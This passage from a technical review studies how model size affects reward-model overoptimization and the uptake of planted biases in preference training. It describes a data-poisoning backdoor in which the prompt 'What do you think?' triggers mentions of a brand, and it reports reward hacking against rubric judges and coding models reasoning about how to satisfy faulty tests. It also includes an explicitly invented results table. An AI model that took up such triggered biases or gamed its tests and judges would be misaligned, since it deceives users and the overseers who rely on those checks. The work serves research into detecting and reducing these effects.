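Suppose the labels reward quality plus $b$ times a bias, both independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The law limits the gain in this biased score, and quality and the bias share that gain in the same fixed ratio as with the KL budget in the previous section. With $b = 0.5$, raising the score's gain from 3 to 4 standard deviations increases the quality gain from 2.7 to 3.6 and the bias from 1.3 to 1.8. By the formula, this takes about 33 times as many comparisons and a KL budget of at least 8 nats. More biased data therefore improves quality here,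 but it increases the bias in the same proportion. If the bias conflicts with quality strongly enough, more data makes answers worse.

A reward model may start out more biased than its labels, but more training data can reduce the bias. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using votes as labels. The models' choices correlated more strongly with length and formatting than the voters' choices did. This gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

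The learning curves suggest that this is because the model learned "longer is better" first and the exceptions later. Early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly stable while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

More data from the same source should therefore move a reward model's bias toward the bias in its labels, whether it starts above or below that level, and not toward zero. Other evidence suggests that more pairs alone may not make a reward model better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on a combination of existing public preference datasets did not outperform one trained on the project's curated mixture.

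Reweighting individual pairs may help more. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated how each training pair affected a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model and reweighted the data to reduce its style biases. Accuracy on test pairs where style favored the wrong answer rose by 14.2 percentage points. The same pair weights reduced bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, but worked only partially for a Llama model. Similar pairs seem to teach the bias across sizes within one model family.

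### Smaller models and the pull of length

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. In all three, the policy has an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

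The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4's preference for the policy's summaries over the dataset's.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, even though training never scored fresh answers with a reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The fit therefore confirms the rise and fall but doesn't show which formula is right.

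The smallest model did worst, moving much further in KL at the same penalty weights and overoptimizing almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization.

To measure reliance on length, the researchers used answer length to predict the log-ratio in the formula above. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger two. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on simple features when its capacity or KL budget is limited.

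If the same holds for a planted bias, the bias would account for its largest share of the policy's movement early in training. Uptake can still rise as that share falls. For example, if length accounts for 40% of a variance of 1 at a small budget and 20% of a variance of 4 at a large one, its contribution has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. The design also can't separate the effect of reward-model size from that of policy size, because the same network serves as both.

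### Later tests with planted data

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, come closest to a size sweep with a planted bias. They altered 3% of the pairs in a preference dataset so that the better answer named a chosen entity whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" They then trained 22 models with DPO and compared how often each named the entity after that phrase with how often a model trained on clean data named it. The table gives the difference, averaged over four entities:

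| Model family | Rise in mentions, in percentage points, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 1.5B: 29; 3B: 16; 7B: 31; 14B: 78; 32B: 54 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4B: 37; 14B: 82 |
| OLMo | 1B: 10; 7B: 15 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11; 9B: 9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 2; 9B: 1 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 67; 13B: 12 |

On average, uptake broadly rises with size in the Qwen families and falls steeply in Llama 2, but entities differ greatly. In Qwen2.5, the rise for Starbucks was 14 points at 3 billion parameters and 78 at 7 billion. For Tesla it was still 4 points at 7 billion and reached 77 at 14 billion. A researcher who tested only one entity could easily mistake such a jump for a general threshold.

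Changing the amount of planted data could move these jumps. Fu and colleagues fit the logarithm of the mention rate as a linear function of the poisoned share, whereas in the description quoted earlier, each doubling of the share adds the same amount. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the rate by about 4.2. At a share of 3%, one model can therefore be short of its steep rise while another is already past it.

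*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models learned undesirable behaviour faster on average when researchers fine-tuned them directly on poisoned data. Gemma 2 probably showed the reverse trend, which agrees with its slight decline in the table.

These results are consistent with the finding that larger reward models rely less on length. Forum voters often prefer the shorter answer, so a model that judges content well can beat one that counts words. In the planted pairs, the better answer always names the entity. Larger models may simply fit whatever pattern the labels support.

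Greater capability doesn't remove every natural bias either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that leading reward models were about as sensitive as an older, less competitive reward model to the writing styles of particular language models.

### Does the size of the policy matter?

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy's KL increased less per training step, so a plot against steps would have made it look slower to overoptimize.

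A newer study with larger policies found a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that three stronger judges all rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. Nobody had planted these errors, and the researchers didn't compare the policies at equal KL.

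The same study gives reason not to use a judge's size as a measure of its accuracy. On medical answers, a judge with 30 billion parameters wrongly credited 37% of criteria, while a 20-billion-parameter judge from another developer wrongly credited 5%.

Policy size may matter more when a reward is hard to exploit. Beigi and colleagues trained coding models with up to 32 billion parameters against faulty tests and observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. A policy needs no such reasoning to name a coffee machine, so there is less reason to expect larger policies to take up that bias faster.

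### Designing a size sweep

A size sweep needs to measure how strongly reward models of each size learn the planted bias from the same data, and separately test whether the uptake curve still depends on size when the bias is equally strong.

Experimenters can answer the first without training a policy. They choose three reward-model sizes from one family, since different families inherit different biases, and train a planted and a control model at each size on the same comparisons. Matched pairs then give the planted strength. Invented results for the coffee-machine bias might look like this:

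| Reward model | Score gap beyond the control's | Standard deviation of scores | Planted strength | Weight on the planted model for a strength of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Large | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The raw gap triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the planted strength rises by only half. For the second question, experimenters blend each planted model with its control, using the weights in the last column, so that all three have a strength of 0.4. They then divide each blended reward by its standard deviation to make a given KL penalty comparable across sizes. The weights assume that blending hardly changes the spread, so experimenters should repeat the matched-pair check on the blend.

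Without this step, the sweep would mostly measure differences in strength. In the ideal model, a bias that starts at 10% reaches 52% at 16 nats if its strength is 0.4 and 77% if its strength is 0.6. A reader could easily mistake that gap for an effect of size on the policy's training.

Reward models of the same size also differ by chance, so eight policy runs against one large reward model don't show how large reward models behave in general. It is better to train four reward models per size and split the eight runs among them, two per reward model. With three reward-model sizes, two policy sizes, and both planted and control rewards, this design requires 24 reward models and 96 policy runs. Best-of-n can serve as a low-compute pilot because all 24 reward models can score the same pool of answers.

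Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. To help separate the effects of size and accuracy, experimenters could add a condition that gives the small reward model more data, with the same share of planted pairs, until its loss matches the large one's. If the two models' uptake curves match at equal planted strength, accuracy probably explains the original difference better than size does.

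The comparison should use whole curves, because two runs may both end at a bias rate of 98% even though one passed 50% at step 100 and the other at step 400. For each run, experimenters can plot the log-odds of the bias against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and compare the slopes, which the ideal model predicts will be about 0.57 at a strength of 0.4. Log-odds make policies with different starting rates easier to compare. A second plot, against steps, would show whether a larger policy takes up the bias more slowly only because it moves less per step.
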